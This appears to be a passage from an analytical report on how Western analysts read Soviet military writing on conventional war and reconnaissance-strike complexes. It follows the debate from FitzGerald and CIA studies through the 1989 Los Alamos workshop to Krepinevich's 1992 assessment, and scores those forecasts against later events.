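An army with an independent conventional option would be expected to practise winning without nuclear weapons. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986) found that the Pact did this only in part. In many recent exercises, Pact forces broke through NATO's first main defence line, which Pact planners placed along the river Weser, without a nuclear response from NATO. But no major exercise had carried the advance beyond the Rhine without either side using nuclear weapons. Several of the non-nuclear exercises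 stopped at the Rhine with a hint that nuclear strikes were about to begin.

In 1979, two years after Tula, the Pact was still rehearsing a war in which NATO launched massive nuclear strikes on the first day. Pact analysts had seen no such strikes in a NATO exercise since 1962. The 1979 exercise is the only one in the paper firmly dated between 1978 and 1982, because censors removed most names and dates before releasing it. The exercises that support FitzGerald's argument were described as "recent" in 1986, and some may have taken place well after 1982.

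Pact planners considered four cases for NATO's use of nuclear weapons. NATO might strike massively at the outset, strike to save its line on the Weser, strike to hold the Rhine, or not strike at all. The planners treated a massive initial strike as the worst case, and a strike to hold the Rhine as virtually certain if their troops got that far. The possibility that NATO would not strike had begun to receive more attention, but the CIA judged that the Soviet military saw only a small chance of it. The planners also recognised that a successful conventional offensive would push NATO toward using nuclear weapons. They therefore meant to hold back aircraft and missiles for a nuclear strike at the moment when the troops attacking the Rhine would most need them.

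FitzGerald's reading allowed for the Soviets keeping some nuclear weapons in reserve, as any army facing a nuclear-armed enemy would. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Tactical Forces* (1985) is harder to reconcile with that reading. According to the study, the Soviets thought a conventional war with NATO was likely to escalate, so their nuclear forces in Europe would finish preparing for full-scale nuclear war before the conventional fighting began. Soviet writings also allowed for using nuclear weapons first if the Soviets faced defeat in a conventional war.

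This evidence also depends partly on texts. The agency's analysts drew on manuals, staff courses and restricted articles, some up to ten years old, so they could have missed a change in the late 1970s. Still, a staff manual on how to prepare a nuclear strike has more authority than a newspaper article about American intentions.

The CIA's work on exercises also offers a simpler explanation for what Soviet officers wrote about NATO. They had watched NATO's exercises, where the conventional phase grew from one day or a few days in the early 1960s to four or five days by the mid-1970s and about a week by the end of that decade. Officers who wrote that NATO was moving toward conventional war were reporting what their own side had seen. The Pact then lengthened the conventional phase in its own planning to match. FitzGerald used her idea of a "foil" to find a real trend in Soviet thinking, but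 she mistook reports about NATO, and the Pact's imitation of it, for a coded announcement.

### What a General Staff officer remembered

After the Cold War, analysts could question Soviet officers and officials directly. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull collected several years of these interviews in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a 1995 study by the contractor BDM for the Office of Net Assessment. John Hines, who led the work, had a stake in the subject because he had co-written a 1983 article on the Soviet conventional offensive that FitzGerald quoted in support of her case.

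His most useful witness was General Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed its classified volumes on operations. In December 1990 Danilevich described how long the staff had expected a war to stay conventional.

| Date | In print | General Staff's view, as Danilevich recalled it | Exercises, according to the CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-1970s | Some officers still expect a defence against missiles | Hours or days of conventional war | NATO practises four or five conventional days |
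| 1977 | Brezhnev's speech at Tula | Five or six days | NATO moves toward about a week |
| 1979 | Ogarkov: conventional war "for a certain period of time" | The whole first operation, "into France", could stay conventional | The Pact still rehearses nuclear strikes on day one |
| 1980–81 | Ustinov: Washington plans a long non-nuclear war | The entire war might stay conventional | No dated exercise |
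| 1985–86 | Sidorov: an "independent" kind of war | Work continues on a fuller theory of conventional war | No major Pact exercise has passed the Rhine without nuclear use |

On the direction of Soviet thinking, Danilevich supports FitzGerald more than the CIA papers do. By the early 1980s the General Staff took seriously a war that was conventional from start to finish. But his account does not support FitzGerald's date, or the idea that the change was a single decision. In 1977 the staff expected less than a week of conventional fighting, and an idea of conventional war that could properly be called "independent" came three or four years later. Interviewed again in 1992, Danilevich said that the staff had come to recognise a separate non-nuclear period gradually and that it "did not change overnight". He linked the growing expectation of conventional war to NATO's exercises, which seemed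 to show more caution about nuclear weapons.

FitzGerald also went further than Danilevich would have on nuclear weapons, writing that a Soviet consensus now saw nuclear war as an instrument of policy "only in theory". When Hines asked how the Politburo and the General Staff had come to realise that nuclear weapons had no military use, Danilevich replied that neither had reached that conclusion. He said they had decided that using the weapons on a huge scale was senseless, and had begun looking for limited ways to use them.

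The Soviet leadership already knew what it admitted at Tula. In a 1972 exercise, the General Staff told Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. When asked to press a button that would launch missiles with dummy warheads, Brezhnev turned pale and asked several times for assurance that nothing real would happen. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* points out that Soviet leaders knew nuclear war would be a catastrophe and still supported preparations to fight one. A public statement that nobody could win such a war was therefore weak evidence that the preparations had changed.

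Danilevich's dates are also uncertain. The 1990 conversation survives only in a paraphrase from notes, and he was recalling events a decade or more old. In 1992 he gave two different ranges of years for the same change within a few sentences. He also said that the staff had dropped the preemptive nuclear strike from all its exercises by the early 1980s, but the CIA's papers of 1985 and 1986 describe a strong Soviet preference for preemption. He may have meant only intercontinental missiles, or the CIA may have relied on old manuals. Either way, his recollections can show that 1977 is too early for an independent option, but not which year is correct.

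### Counting marshals

FitzGerald defended her method by arguing that changes in Soviet doctrine had often first appeared as changes in standard formulas. The way the Soviet press worked supports her. *Soviet Military Thinking and Nuclear Weapons Issues* (Clark and Laird, 1990) explained that debate before Gorbachev's policy of openness was narrow and controlled by the Communist Party. If several marshals in such a system adopted the same unusual phrase, somebody had probably approved it, so the phrase was evidence of the official line.

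The same control makes the marshals poor independent witnesses. Suppose a phrase is twice as likely to appear if a policy exists as if it does not, a likelihood ratio of 2. Five officers who each chose the phrase independently would give a combined ratio of 2⁵, or 32, while five officers repeating one approved text would give a ratio not much above 2. A colleague of Danilevich's told Hines that Danilevich had written much of what appeared under Ogarkov's name in the late 1970s and early 1980s. FitzGerald was therefore reading someone very well informed, but some of the agreement between Ogarkov's articles and the General Staff's thinking arose because Danilevich contributed to both.

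The party's control over military writing also had gaps. FitzGerald pointed out that Ogarkov ruled out first use of nuclear weapons in print in 1979, three years before Brezhnev made the same pledge to the United Nations, and she inferred that the Politburo did not necessarily censor senior officers. If a marshal could publish a position before the leadership adopted it, a new phrase might reflect only what one officer was advocating, and the leadership might never adopt it.

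Even a genuine official line is weak evidence of how money will be spent, because officers can agree on it and still fight over what to buy. FitzGerald found no sign in print of a dispute within the military over new conventional technology, and she rejected the popular view that Ogarkov had lost his post by pressing for it. Danilevich, however, remembered a good deal of friction. By his account, Ustinov usually sided with the arms industry, built strategy around the weapons it offered, and put pressure on Ogarkov. Yet FitzGerald's consensus includes Ustinov. He and Ogarkov could both say that precision weapons mattered without settling which factories would get the orders.

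The General Staff's preparations for a long conventional war show how much Soviet purchases could differ from the themes of published Soviet writing. The staff expected to lose about 20,000 tanks a year while Soviet factories built 10,000 to 12,000, and it believed that American industry could expand much faster than Soviet industry. It therefore built up a surplus of tanks in peacetime and kept old ones in service, and at one point the factories made six types at once. Danilevich called tanks "our main trump card" in a conventional war. A reader of the marshals' articles would have been right that the Soviet Union was preparing for such a war, but would probably have expected more of the money to go to sensors and guided missiles.

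FitzGerald looked for Soviet actions that matched the writing, and she pointed to new, more accurate short-range missiles in Central Europe. But those missiles could carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and the CIA warned that the visible preparations for a conventional launch would probably look just like those for a nuclear one. The missiles therefore fitted her reading and the opposite one about equally well.

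War plans were even further from the published wording. According to Danilevich, the political leaders did not take part in any exercise of this kind after 1972. The General Staff could therefore agree on what it expected without knowing what the Politburo would order in a crisis, and FitzGerald could not have found out from any formula in a military journal either.

### McConnell reads the retreat

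Her colleague James McConnell applied a similar close reading to later texts and found Moscow moving in the opposite direction. In *Soviet Military Strategy Towards 2010*, McConnell (1989) argued that the Soviet Union was preparing to give up conventional advantages on which it had "spent a fortune" over two decades. The Warsaw Pact had declared its doctrine defensive in 1987, but the Russian word for defence, *oborona*, can mean either having no aggressive aims or fighting from a defensive position. McConnell tried to determine which sense Soviet writers intended.

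He did this by following a debate between two camps. One wanted to absorb an attack and then counterattack into the enemy's territory, as the Red Army had done after the battle of Kursk in 1943. The other wanted to restore the border and stop there, as Soviet forces had done against Japan at Khalkhin Gol in 1939. In 1987 the civilian analyst Andrey Kokoshin and the retired general Valentin Larionov presented Kursk as the model. In September 1988 Kokoshin told an interviewer that this had been accurate three months earlier but was already out of date.

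An author who publicly changes sides is better evidence than another marshal repeating a phrase, because he has given up a position he had defended in print. McConnell could also check what Soviet authors wrote against what the government did. The camp that favoured stopping at the border generally wanted the Soviet Union to cut its forces without waiting for NATO, and the other camp opposed this. When Gorbachev announced his unilateral troop cut in December 1988, McConnell took the dispute as settled.

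McConnell's longer-range forecast was much less successful. He expected nuclear forces and space weapons to become the main field of Soviet military competition in the twenty-first century, but the Soviet Union broke up two years after he wrote. He had warned that trends can reverse, and that nobody at the start of the 1980s could have predicted Gorbachev's reforms. He thought Western governments were right to remain sceptical until Soviet words became deeds, but he would not dismiss the words, because talk was not cheap, "it is only cheaper than action". In the less than three years between FitzGerald's paper and his, the long-term goal she had described had become something that Moscow was ready to bargain away.

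## The 1989 dispute over whether the Soviet Union would build what it described

By the summer of 1989, American specialists could see that Moscow was giving up military advantages, but they disagreed about what it hoped to gain. On 20 July the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, held a one-day workshop on Soviet political and military trends. The speakers came from organisations including the CIA, the National Intelligence Council, the RAND Corporation and the Army's Soviet studies office. Pilat and Garrity (1990) summarised the discussion in *The Soviet Union* without saying who had argued what.

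The participants largely agreed that the Soviet system was in crisis, that reform would take decades, and that Moscow wanted to slow the West's military use of new technology. They disagreed about why Moscow wanted the delay. Those who reasoned from Soviet military writing and changes in the forces concluded that the Soviet military was preparing for the next round of competition. Those who reasoned from the economy and political leaders' statements concluded that Moscow wanted to avoid that round altogether. Pilat and Garrity did not name the two sides, so this report calls them the "doctrine group" and the "economy group."

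### Giving up tanks to get better weapons

The doctrine group pointed out that Moscow's concessions closely matched what Soviet officers had been forecasting for years, that quality would matter more than numbers. In the talks on conventional forces in Europe, Moscow had accepted parity with NATO in tanks, armoured personnel carriers, artillery, attack aircraft and attack helicopters, which meant giving up more than NATO did. A general who believed the forecasts might not mind, because he expected much of this equipment to lose its value anyway. If the talks also held back Western technology, a smaller Soviet army with better weapons could gain an advantage.

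The army also seemed to be changing its structure, replacing some divisions and regiments with corps and brigades built from battalions of mixed arms. Such units might suit a fast battle under long-range fire, but they might also save manpower, support a more defensive posture (as the Soviets said), or get the most out of a treaty. Pilat and Garrity listed all of these explanations and thought it too early to choose among them, so the reorganisation gave little support to the doctrine group's view.

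The group explained the generals' cooperation as a reverse "Faustian bargain", in which the generals would accept cuts now in return for advanced weapons later. Gorbachev's economic restructuring, *perestroika*, was supposed to produce factories that could build weapons faster and more cheaply, and recruits educated enough to use them. This was a common view at the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev’s Economy* quotes a study's editors, who thought the military had "bought into" the programme because it expected to be a major beneficiary. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) lists microelectronics, computers and telecommunications among the technologies Gorbachev had singled out, and a reconnaissance-strike complex needs all three.

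On this reading, the Soviet military would become smaller and better equipped, and would keep resisting any cuts that the West did not match. The forecast depended on the generals staying patient and the factories improving. Becker (1987) had already warned in *Ogarkov's Complaint and Gorbachev's Dilemma* that Gorbachev could worsen the conflict between the party and the military if he failed to keep his promises.

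### Getting out of the race

The economy group accepted that an analyst could construct a very clever Soviet strategy from the military evidence, but objected that Soviet leaders were not behaving as if they had one. Gorbachev and his colleagues openly questioned the previous decades' military buildup. Moscow had deployed intermediate-range nuclear missiles to intimidate Western Europe, and NATO had responded by deploying its own. The Western economies were much larger and better at innovation, so Moscow could expect to lose a longer arms race.

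Political leaders were also overruling the officers whose articles the doctrine group had read. The professional military had publicly opposed unilateral cuts before Gorbachev announced one in December 1988. Civilians were now defining terms such as "reasonable sufficiency", the new standard for how much force the country needed. The economy group accepted that officers might well hold the view of future war in their journals, but doubted they could still make it Soviet policy.

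The state of the economy made large savings on defence attractive. By the workshop's figures, the government's deficit was at least 11 per cent of gross national product (GNP). Nobody in the West knew what share of GNP went to the military. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reports that Gorbachev admitted to 9 per cent on 30 May 1989, while American intelligence estimated 15 to 17 per cent and a private group estimated 23 to 25 per cent.

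The economy group therefore predicted that Moscow would trade away surplus forces, use arms control to slow technological competition, and move more resources into the civilian economy. They thought Moscow would need decades to build the broad industrial base that advanced weapons required. They allowed for a reversal if hard-liners overthrew Gorbachev, but considered it a grave mistake to base American policy on the idea that his concessions were a trick.

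The two forecasts conflicted less than the participants' tone suggests. The doctrine group mostly described what Soviet officers wanted, while the economy group mostly described what politicians would pay for. A forecaster who asks whether "the Soviet Union" intends to adopt a weapon has to decide whose intentions count. By 1989 the politicians' intentions counted, and military journals were a poor source of evidence about them.

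### What happened after the workshop

East Germany opened the Berlin Wall less than four months later. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, joined an attempt to overthrow Gorbachev, which failed within days. The Soviet Union dissolved in December without fielding the complexes.

The economy group came closer to the truth. By August 1990, Lambeth (1990) reported in *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?* that there were moves to reduce weapons production and shift a sizable part of the arms industry to civilian work. He found that civilian researchers and the Foreign Ministry had eroded the military's monopoly on defence policy. The Defence Ministry and the General Staff still worked out the operational and technical details, and Lambeth saw no sign that they would let civilians take part, so Soviet officers could keep planning for high-technology war after losing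 control of the money for it.

Both groups failed to foresee the Soviet collapse. The workshop's participants expected a crisis lasting a decade or more, thought Gorbachev looked likely to stay in power, and considered Soviet intervention in Hungary or Poland still possible. The absence of complexes in 1991 is weak evidence for either side of their dispute, because an army preparing for the late 1990s would have had little to show after 29 months.

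Spending decisions were a better test. Pilat and Garrity listed signs of real change, including less military research, delays to new models of tanks, aircraft and artillery, and new plants for civilian industry. The doctrine group could easily explain the loss of old tanks, but a deep cut in military research would have been much harder to explain, since the generals were supposed to be giving up old weapons in return for new ones. Moscow's 1987 agreement to destroy its accurate SS-23 missiles was already evidence against such a bargain.

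### The exercises of 1983 and 1984

Whether the Soviet Union could have built the complexes is a separate question from whether it still wanted to in 1989, and most of the evidence about its ability predates that year. According to *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, the General Staff tried out the new ideas in exercises from 1980 and made them the centre of Zapad-83 ("West-83"), which rehearsed a war in which both sides used precision weapons. Troops practised protecting themselves from such weapons and attacking the enemy's complexes, and commanders practised controlling Soviet ones. Zapad-84 repeated the theme on a larger scale, up to the strategic level. General Varennikov, head of the General Staff's operations directorate, thought the manoeuvres had confirmed the Staff's basic assumptions about future war.

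The exercises are good evidence that the General Staff wanted its own complexes, because officers who were only describing NATO would have had no reason to practise commanding Soviet ones. At least some news of this reached Washington, since the 1985 estimate on airbases mentioned several years of experiments.

The exercises provide much less evidence about equipment. The chapter names no radar, data link or missile unit that took part, and no prototype of a complete complex. A staff can learn a great deal from an exercise in which umpires announce what a missing radar would have detected, but the exercise cannot show whether the radar would work. Varennikov's verdict concerned ideas about war, and he had helped run the exercises he was judging.

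In Afghanistan, Soviet troops tried to link reconnaissance, command and fire in a few local operations but could not do so across the country. The chapter treats this failure as a sign of technological weakness. That is partly fair, but the complexes were not meant for use against guerrillas in mountains, and the Soviet army had first practised with them on a large scale only in 1983. The war shows that the army did not have the equipment in quantity, but it shows little about how the complexes would have performed against NATO's tanks.

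### Ogarkov's demotion and his complaint

Analysts have offered at least three explanations for Marshal Ogarkov's demotion in September 1984. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) stresses a dispute over money. By its account, Ogarkov told Konstantin Chernenko, then the party leader, that the economy could not meet the needs of defence, and Chernenko refused to accept this claim. On the day of the demotion, editorials in *Pravda* and *Red Star* endorsed Chernenko's preference for consumer goods.

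*The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* puts more weight on Ogarkov's feud with Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, which worsened after Ogarkov opposed the invasion of Afghanistan. At a 1987 conference, the political scientist Jeremy Azrael offered a third reason, that Ustinov was ill and the leadership feared it could not stop Ogarkov from succeeding him (in the Kennan Institute's *Soviet Defense Policy*, 1989). All three reasons could be true. The dispute over money matters most for a forecast, and Ogarkov had been losing it for years. The five-year plan adopted in 1981 gave priority to light industry and put a third of all investment into agriculture.

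In 1985, though, a reader could easily have misjudged Ogarkov's demotion. He went on to command Soviet forces in the western theatre, opposite NATO, and his April 1985 book repeated his message. That July, Bodansky (1985) wrote in the *Washington Times*, in *Ogarkov tells how Soviets can win war in Europe*, that Ogarkov had "formulated and implemented" a new grand strategy. Rumours that Gorbachev would bring him back stopped only after the middle of 1986.

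Ogarkov was less confident than Bodansky. In the mid-1980s he wrote that the new weapons were not yet available in sufficient quantities to begin a new stage in building the Soviet forces. He worried that the army would therefore keep its existing methods, with no revolutionary change in its structure or operations. He was campaigning for money, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But he was also in a position to know, and a careful reader of Soviet doctrine could have found him saying there that the armed forces had not yet begun the revolution he was famous for announcing.

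Gorbachev gave the military his first instructions in July 1985, when he met senior commanders in Minsk. He reportedly told them to expect no growth in the military budget from 1986 to 1990, but also stressed the need to modernise conventional forces. The CIA could not corroborate the details. If they are right, both the doctrine group and the economy group could have cited the speech as evidence.

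### Chips, software and metal

The best early evidence on fielding came from analysts who studied computers and hardly mentioned doctrine. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (March 1985) compared when American and Soviet producers first delivered equivalent civilian products. The analysts thought civilian machines were a fair guide to military ones.

| Technology | Soviet lag behind the United States |
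|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Large real-time software | 5 to 10 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |

Comparing delivery dates understates the gap when a country can make only a few good samples. The analysts thought the American lead would be several years longer if they could take quantity and quality into account. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which would be about 60,000 to 600,000 a year.

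Suppose the Soviet army wanted 1,000 missiles, each carrying 20 submunitions that could find their own targets. With one processor in each submunition, it would need 20,000 processors, which is a third of a year's national output at the low end of the range and about 3 per cent at the high end. The Soviet Union could probably have equipped a few showpiece units at either level, and the CIA thought the country had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only small numbers. Equipping a whole army would have been much harder, and the data links, radars and command posts would have needed chips as well.

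The Soviet Union also lagged in software, and the CIA judged that this had probably seriously harmed systems that handled large amounts of data in real time, including those for command and control. A command post that has to match targets to launchers within minutes must also process data in real time, though on a smaller scale. The analysts expected computers to spread more slowly through Soviet forces than through American forces, especially in mobile battlefield systems.

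One factory shows why money and stolen designs could not close the gap quickly. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, which resists radiation. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, under 5 per cent of its capacity for that period, because Soviet base metals were too poor, not because of any fault in the Japanese machines.

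The Soviet arms industry had long worked around such weaknesses. At the 1987 conference, the economist Ed Hewett described it as an "island" of quality inside a backward economy, with priority for whatever it needed. This arrangement had made the Soviet Union one of the world's two leading military powers. But Hewett thought the wider economy might become unable to support forces that relied on high technology. The Yerevan plant had the same difficulty on a small scale, because the arms industry still depended on the wider economy for its metal.

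### Weighing the causes

Accounts of why the Soviet Union did not adopt the complexes usually combine politics, economic weakness, industrial backwardness and military culture. These factors became visible at different times.

| Cause | Evidence by 1985 | Evidence by 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Ogarkov's demotion; a plan that favoured farming and light industry | Leaders questioning the buildup; a troop cut that officers had opposed |
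| Economy | Known difficulties in the civilian sector | A large deficit; reforms that had deepened the crisis |
| Industry | Late chips in small numbers; weak software | No improvement in the quality of output under the 1988 plan |
| Military culture | Little | Services avoiding changes that the General Staff had ordered |

Industrial limits probably did the most to keep the numbers down. Even if Chernenko had given Ogarkov everything he asked for in 1984, the factories would still have had to learn to make good chips by the million. Politics explains why the leadership did not pay for a slower or smaller programme, such as a few complexes in East Germany. The weak economy contributed to both problems because it made defence spending a greater sacrifice for the rest of the country. Soviet output grew by 4.0 per cent a year from 1966 to 1975, but by only 2.2 per cent a year from 1981 to 1984.

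The case for military culture as the obstacle is weaker. *Conflict and Consensus in the Soviet Armed Forces* (Gottemoeller, 1989) describes how the ground forces, the strategic rocket forces and the navy tried to cope with or avoid the General Staff's changes between 1978 and 1988. Officers attached to their tanks and missiles could certainly have delayed a new kind of army. But industry never delivered the complexes in bulk, so the officers never had the chance to turn them down, and nobody can say how much they would have resisted.

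The table also makes 1985 look clearer than it was. Its industrial evidence came from a secret paper, so a reader without a security clearance had little more than the press, the demotion and Ogarkov's own complaint. The CIA's analysts admitted in 1987 that they had understood much of the quarrel over defence spending only after later events showed its significance. By then they could see that Soviet spending on military hardware had grown by only 1 to 2 per cent a year since about 1976, so purchases were close to flat while the theory of a military-technical revolution developed.

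### Was the shortfall visible before the collapse?

A defender of the doctrine group could say that the case proves very little, because the Soviet state ended before the forecast could be tested. On this view the forecast did not fail, and no method of reading military journals could have foreseen the state's end.

The shortfall was visible years before the Soviet Union was in danger of breaking up. The CIA had described the state of Soviet chips and software in March 1985, Ogarkov had complained of having too few weapons, and the party had refused him the money. If the journals had described a programme that was on schedule, the army should have had at least some complexes in regular service by 1989.

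That reply is strong for the 1980s, but the evidence was more mixed than it suggests. In 1983 the CIA reported that the Soviets had narrowed the American lead in nearly all the key military technologies. It found that the leadership still strongly supported weapons research, and that the civilian economy's troubles did not seem to have affected that research. Investment in the ministries that built weapons had risen by 83 per cent between the early and late 1970s, partly to prepare factories for more advanced systems. Flat purchases could have meant that the military was waiting for the next generation of weapons. The paper on computers, though pessimistic, gave the Soviets about an even chance of a breakthrough in areas such as optical computing or optical storage, which might have helped with real-time reconnaissance.

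The 1983 and 1985 papers can both be right, because laboratories can catch up while factories fall behind. Building the complexes depended on the factories, so an analyst who had read both papers in 1985 had good reason to doubt that Soviet forces would have complexes in useful numbers by 1990. The same analyst could not have ruled them out for 2005, after a generation of investment in microelectronics. The doctrine group was thinking of that longer period, but the Soviet Union collapsed before the group's view could be tested.

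## The Pentagon's 1992 assessment and how its forecasts turned out

Most American readers of Soviet military writing wanted to know what the Soviet Union would do, a question that became moot when the country dissolved in December 1991. Andrew Marshall, the director of the Office of Net Assessment, had also been asking whether the Soviet officers were right about war. If they were, their theory applied to any country with the sensors, computers and missiles, and the United States had most of them.

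### From the 1988 commission to the assessment

The idea reached the top of the American government in 1988 through *Discriminate Deterrence*, a report by the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy to the Secretary of Defense and the president's national security adviser. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter chaired the commission, whose members included Henry Kissinger and Zbigniew Brzezinski. The commission tried to look at least twenty years ahead. It noted that the Soviet military seemed to expect revolutionary changes in war, and thought longer-ranged and more precise weapons could make fighting faster, spread it over a wider area and require new methods.

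The commission also correctly forecast that China might have the world's second or third largest economy by 2010. But it expected the Soviet Union to still exist then and to be ahead of China in military power, and it warned that the Soviet arms industry would increasingly match or surpass American weapons technology unless the United States did more research. The commission had accepted both that Soviet officers understood future war and that Soviet industry could keep up with it, but four years later only the first claim was still worth discussing.

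Marshall and the economist Charles Wolf chaired the commission's working group on the future security environment. The group singled out three likely changes, one of which was a major change in warfare over the next twenty years. Around the end of 1990, Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an Army lieutenant colonel who had recently joined his office, to assess the expected change in warfare. *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich 2002) contains the finished assessment and his account of how he wrote it.

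On 24 January 1991, a week into the air campaign against Iraq, the two men discussed whether they would recognise a new blitzkrieg if they saw one. Marshall formally started the project that August, though he was not sure such an assessment was possible. The office circulated the assessment in July 1992.

The assessment used very little classified information, which was unusual for the office. Krepinevich studied earlier periods of rapid change in warfare and chaired panels of experts from inside and outside the Pentagon. Marshall chose panels partly because he wanted the participants to develop a shared vocabulary. He wrote afterwards that the participants had seemed to agree that the Russian theorists were right.

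A panel of experts is better for spreading an idea than for testing it. In a memorandum released with the Office of Net Assessment's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), Marshall told the Secretary of Defense that there was "a surprising degree of consensus" that a revolution had begun, and that the 1991 Gulf War had done much to create this consensus. Many of the experts were therefore reacting to the same six-week war, in which one side had nearly all the new weapons, so their agreement added little to the evidence from the war itself.

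### Four elements and an analogy

Krepinevich adopted the Soviet term but defined it more strictly. He argued that a military-technical revolution requires new technology, military systems that use it, new operational concepts (ideas about how to fight with those systems), and organisations rebuilt to carry out those concepts. Together these must produce a dramatic rise in effectiveness. The change must be large enough to make the old ways of measuring military strength useless, but it need not be fast.

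France and Germany both had tanks, aircraft and radios in 1940. The French planned to use them to fight more effectively in the style of the First World War, while the Germans had combined them in a new way of fighting, and France fell in six weeks. Britain shows how a country can fail at the last element. It ended the First World War with twelve aircraft carriers, more than all other navies combined, according to the Office of Net Assessment's *Speculative Analysis of RMA Velocity* (2010). But in 1918 it merged its naval airmen into the new Royal Air Force, and the naval staff lost the people who understood air operations at sea. By 1940 Japan and the United States were ahead in naval aviation.

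Krepinevich also used these cases to estimate how long the new revolution would take. Mechanized warfare had taken a generation to develop, and nuclear weapons and their doctrine roughly 10 to 15 years. He compared the Gulf War to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where British tanks broke through the German line but could not hold the ground. By that analogy, the United States in 1992 was at roughly the stage of the early 1920s, with one or two decades of change to come.

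The analogy is more useful for showing how large such a change can be than for dating it. Krepinevich traced the technology to the invention of the transistor, and the first systems to the 1960s and early 1970s, so a reader could just as well have likened the United States of 1992 to the late 1930s. The United States also had no major enemy in 1992, whereas the great powers between the world wars had reason to fear one another. Krepinevich admitted that the competition that had driven Cold War innovation was unlikely to return soon.

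### Scoring the forecasts

Krepinevich hedged almost all his forecasts. He estimated in one place that the change would take another one or two decades, but wrote elsewhere that the transition might take several. The table uses the shorter period, which ended between 2002 and 2012, because no one could yet show that the longer estimate was wrong.

| Forecast in 1992 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
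| Military capabilities may rise tenfold or more | The average American bomb of 2003 did the work of roughly 8 to 13 unguided ones | Largely right for air strikes |
| The change could run another one or two decades | American air forces mostly used guided weapons by 2003; no war between two such forces by 2013 | Right for the United States, too early for rivals |
| Tanks, manned aircraft and large warships will become less central | Manned aircraft delivered most of the guided weapons; the Army kept heavy armour | Wrong for the period |
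| Germany and Japan could compete at once if they chose; China, India and others might begin in about ten years | By 2013 none came close to American capacity for such strikes far from home | Too early |
| Russia will lack the resources to compete for perhaps a decade at least | Russia did not invest heavily in such forces | Right |
| In ten years an opponent like Iraq will "almost certainly" be more formidable than Iraq was in 1990 | Iraq fought in 2003 with old tanks and no air support | Wrong about Iraq |
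| The most formidable threat may be a state that mixes missiles and nuclear weapons with guerrilla methods | American forces mostly fought guerrillas without such weapons | Half right |

Krepinevich called the imagined opponent in the last row a "Streetfighter State". Its leaders would try to keep their aggression too ambiguous to provoke an American response. If war came anyway, they would surround important targets with hostages and put military units beside nuclear reactors or chemical plants. They would try to deny the Americans control of the air, sea or space without seeking it themselves. They might also explode nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage American electronics.

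Watts (2013), in *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, called this speculation prescient because the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq resembled it more than a contest between advanced forces. That is fair about the guerrilla methods, but Krepinevich had said that insurgency and terrorism were already the most common kind of conflict, so predicting more of them was safe. The riskier part of the forecast was the combination of these methods with missiles and nuclear weapons, and the enemies in those wars did not have that combination.

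### What came true for American forces

Figures from two wars against Iraq allow a rough check of the forecast of a tenfold gain. In 1991 about 8 per cent of the munitions American aircraft used were guided. In 2003 about 65 per cent were, by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' count. Applying the Defense Science Board's ratio of 12 to 20 to these shares gives the value of the average bomb in each war.

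- In 1991 the average bomb was worth 0.92 + 0.08 × 12, or about 1.9 unguided bombs, at the low estimate. At the high estimate it was worth about 2.5.
- In 2003 the average bomb was worth 0.35 + 0.65 × 12, or about 8 unguided bombs, at the low estimate. At the high estimate it was worth about 13.

The average bomb therefore improved four- or fivefold between the wars. The gain was around tenfold compared with a force that had only unguided bombs, which is close to what most air forces had in the 1970s. These figures cover only bombs dropped on already located targets and do not measure how much a whole army or navy improved.

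Commanders also became much faster at striking targets. In 1991, drawing up the order that assigned targets to aircraft took several days, and the services' communications systems were incompatible, so someone had to fly the order to the Navy's carriers. In 2003, Krepinevich reported in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that the time between identifying a target and attacking it had fallen to hours, and sometimes minutes.

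Moving targets were harder to hit. By Watts's account, Soviet authors in the 1980s expected a single precision weapon to destroy its target 60 to 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the target could move. In the 1991 Gulf War, the F-117 stealth aircraft had a hit rate of 80 per cent, but American forces had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when a launch had just revealed a launcher's position to nearby aircrews. Watts concluded that the Americans had most of the parts of a reconnaissance-strike complex in that war but had not yet joined them into a system that could hit a fleeting target. They built one during the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks, and special operations forces used it to hunt individual al-Qaeda and Taliban commanders.

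Soviet theory was largely right about weapons and the value of linking them to sensors, but Krepinevich's additions were less accurate. He had argued that large gains depended crucially on new concepts and organisations, and had listed tanks, manned aircraft, large surface ships and large satellites as "sunset systems" that would lose importance. In four campaigns between 1991 and 2003, American forces used more than 53,700 guided weapons. By Watts's count, 3 per cent were long-range cruise missiles and more than 78 per cent were unpowered bombs, which manned fighters and bombers dropped fairly close to their targets. Against weak opponents, at least, the American services got much of the promised gain while keeping their manned aircraft and existing organisation.

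A war game gives the forecast about large warships a little more support. In Millennium Challenge, held in 2002, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the forces that planners expected Iran to have in 2007. He opened with a surprise attack that sank sixteen American ships in the Persian Gulf. The result shows the Navy had reason to worry, but the missiles were simulated, and Iran might not have fought as well as Van Riper did.

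### Was there a revolution at all?

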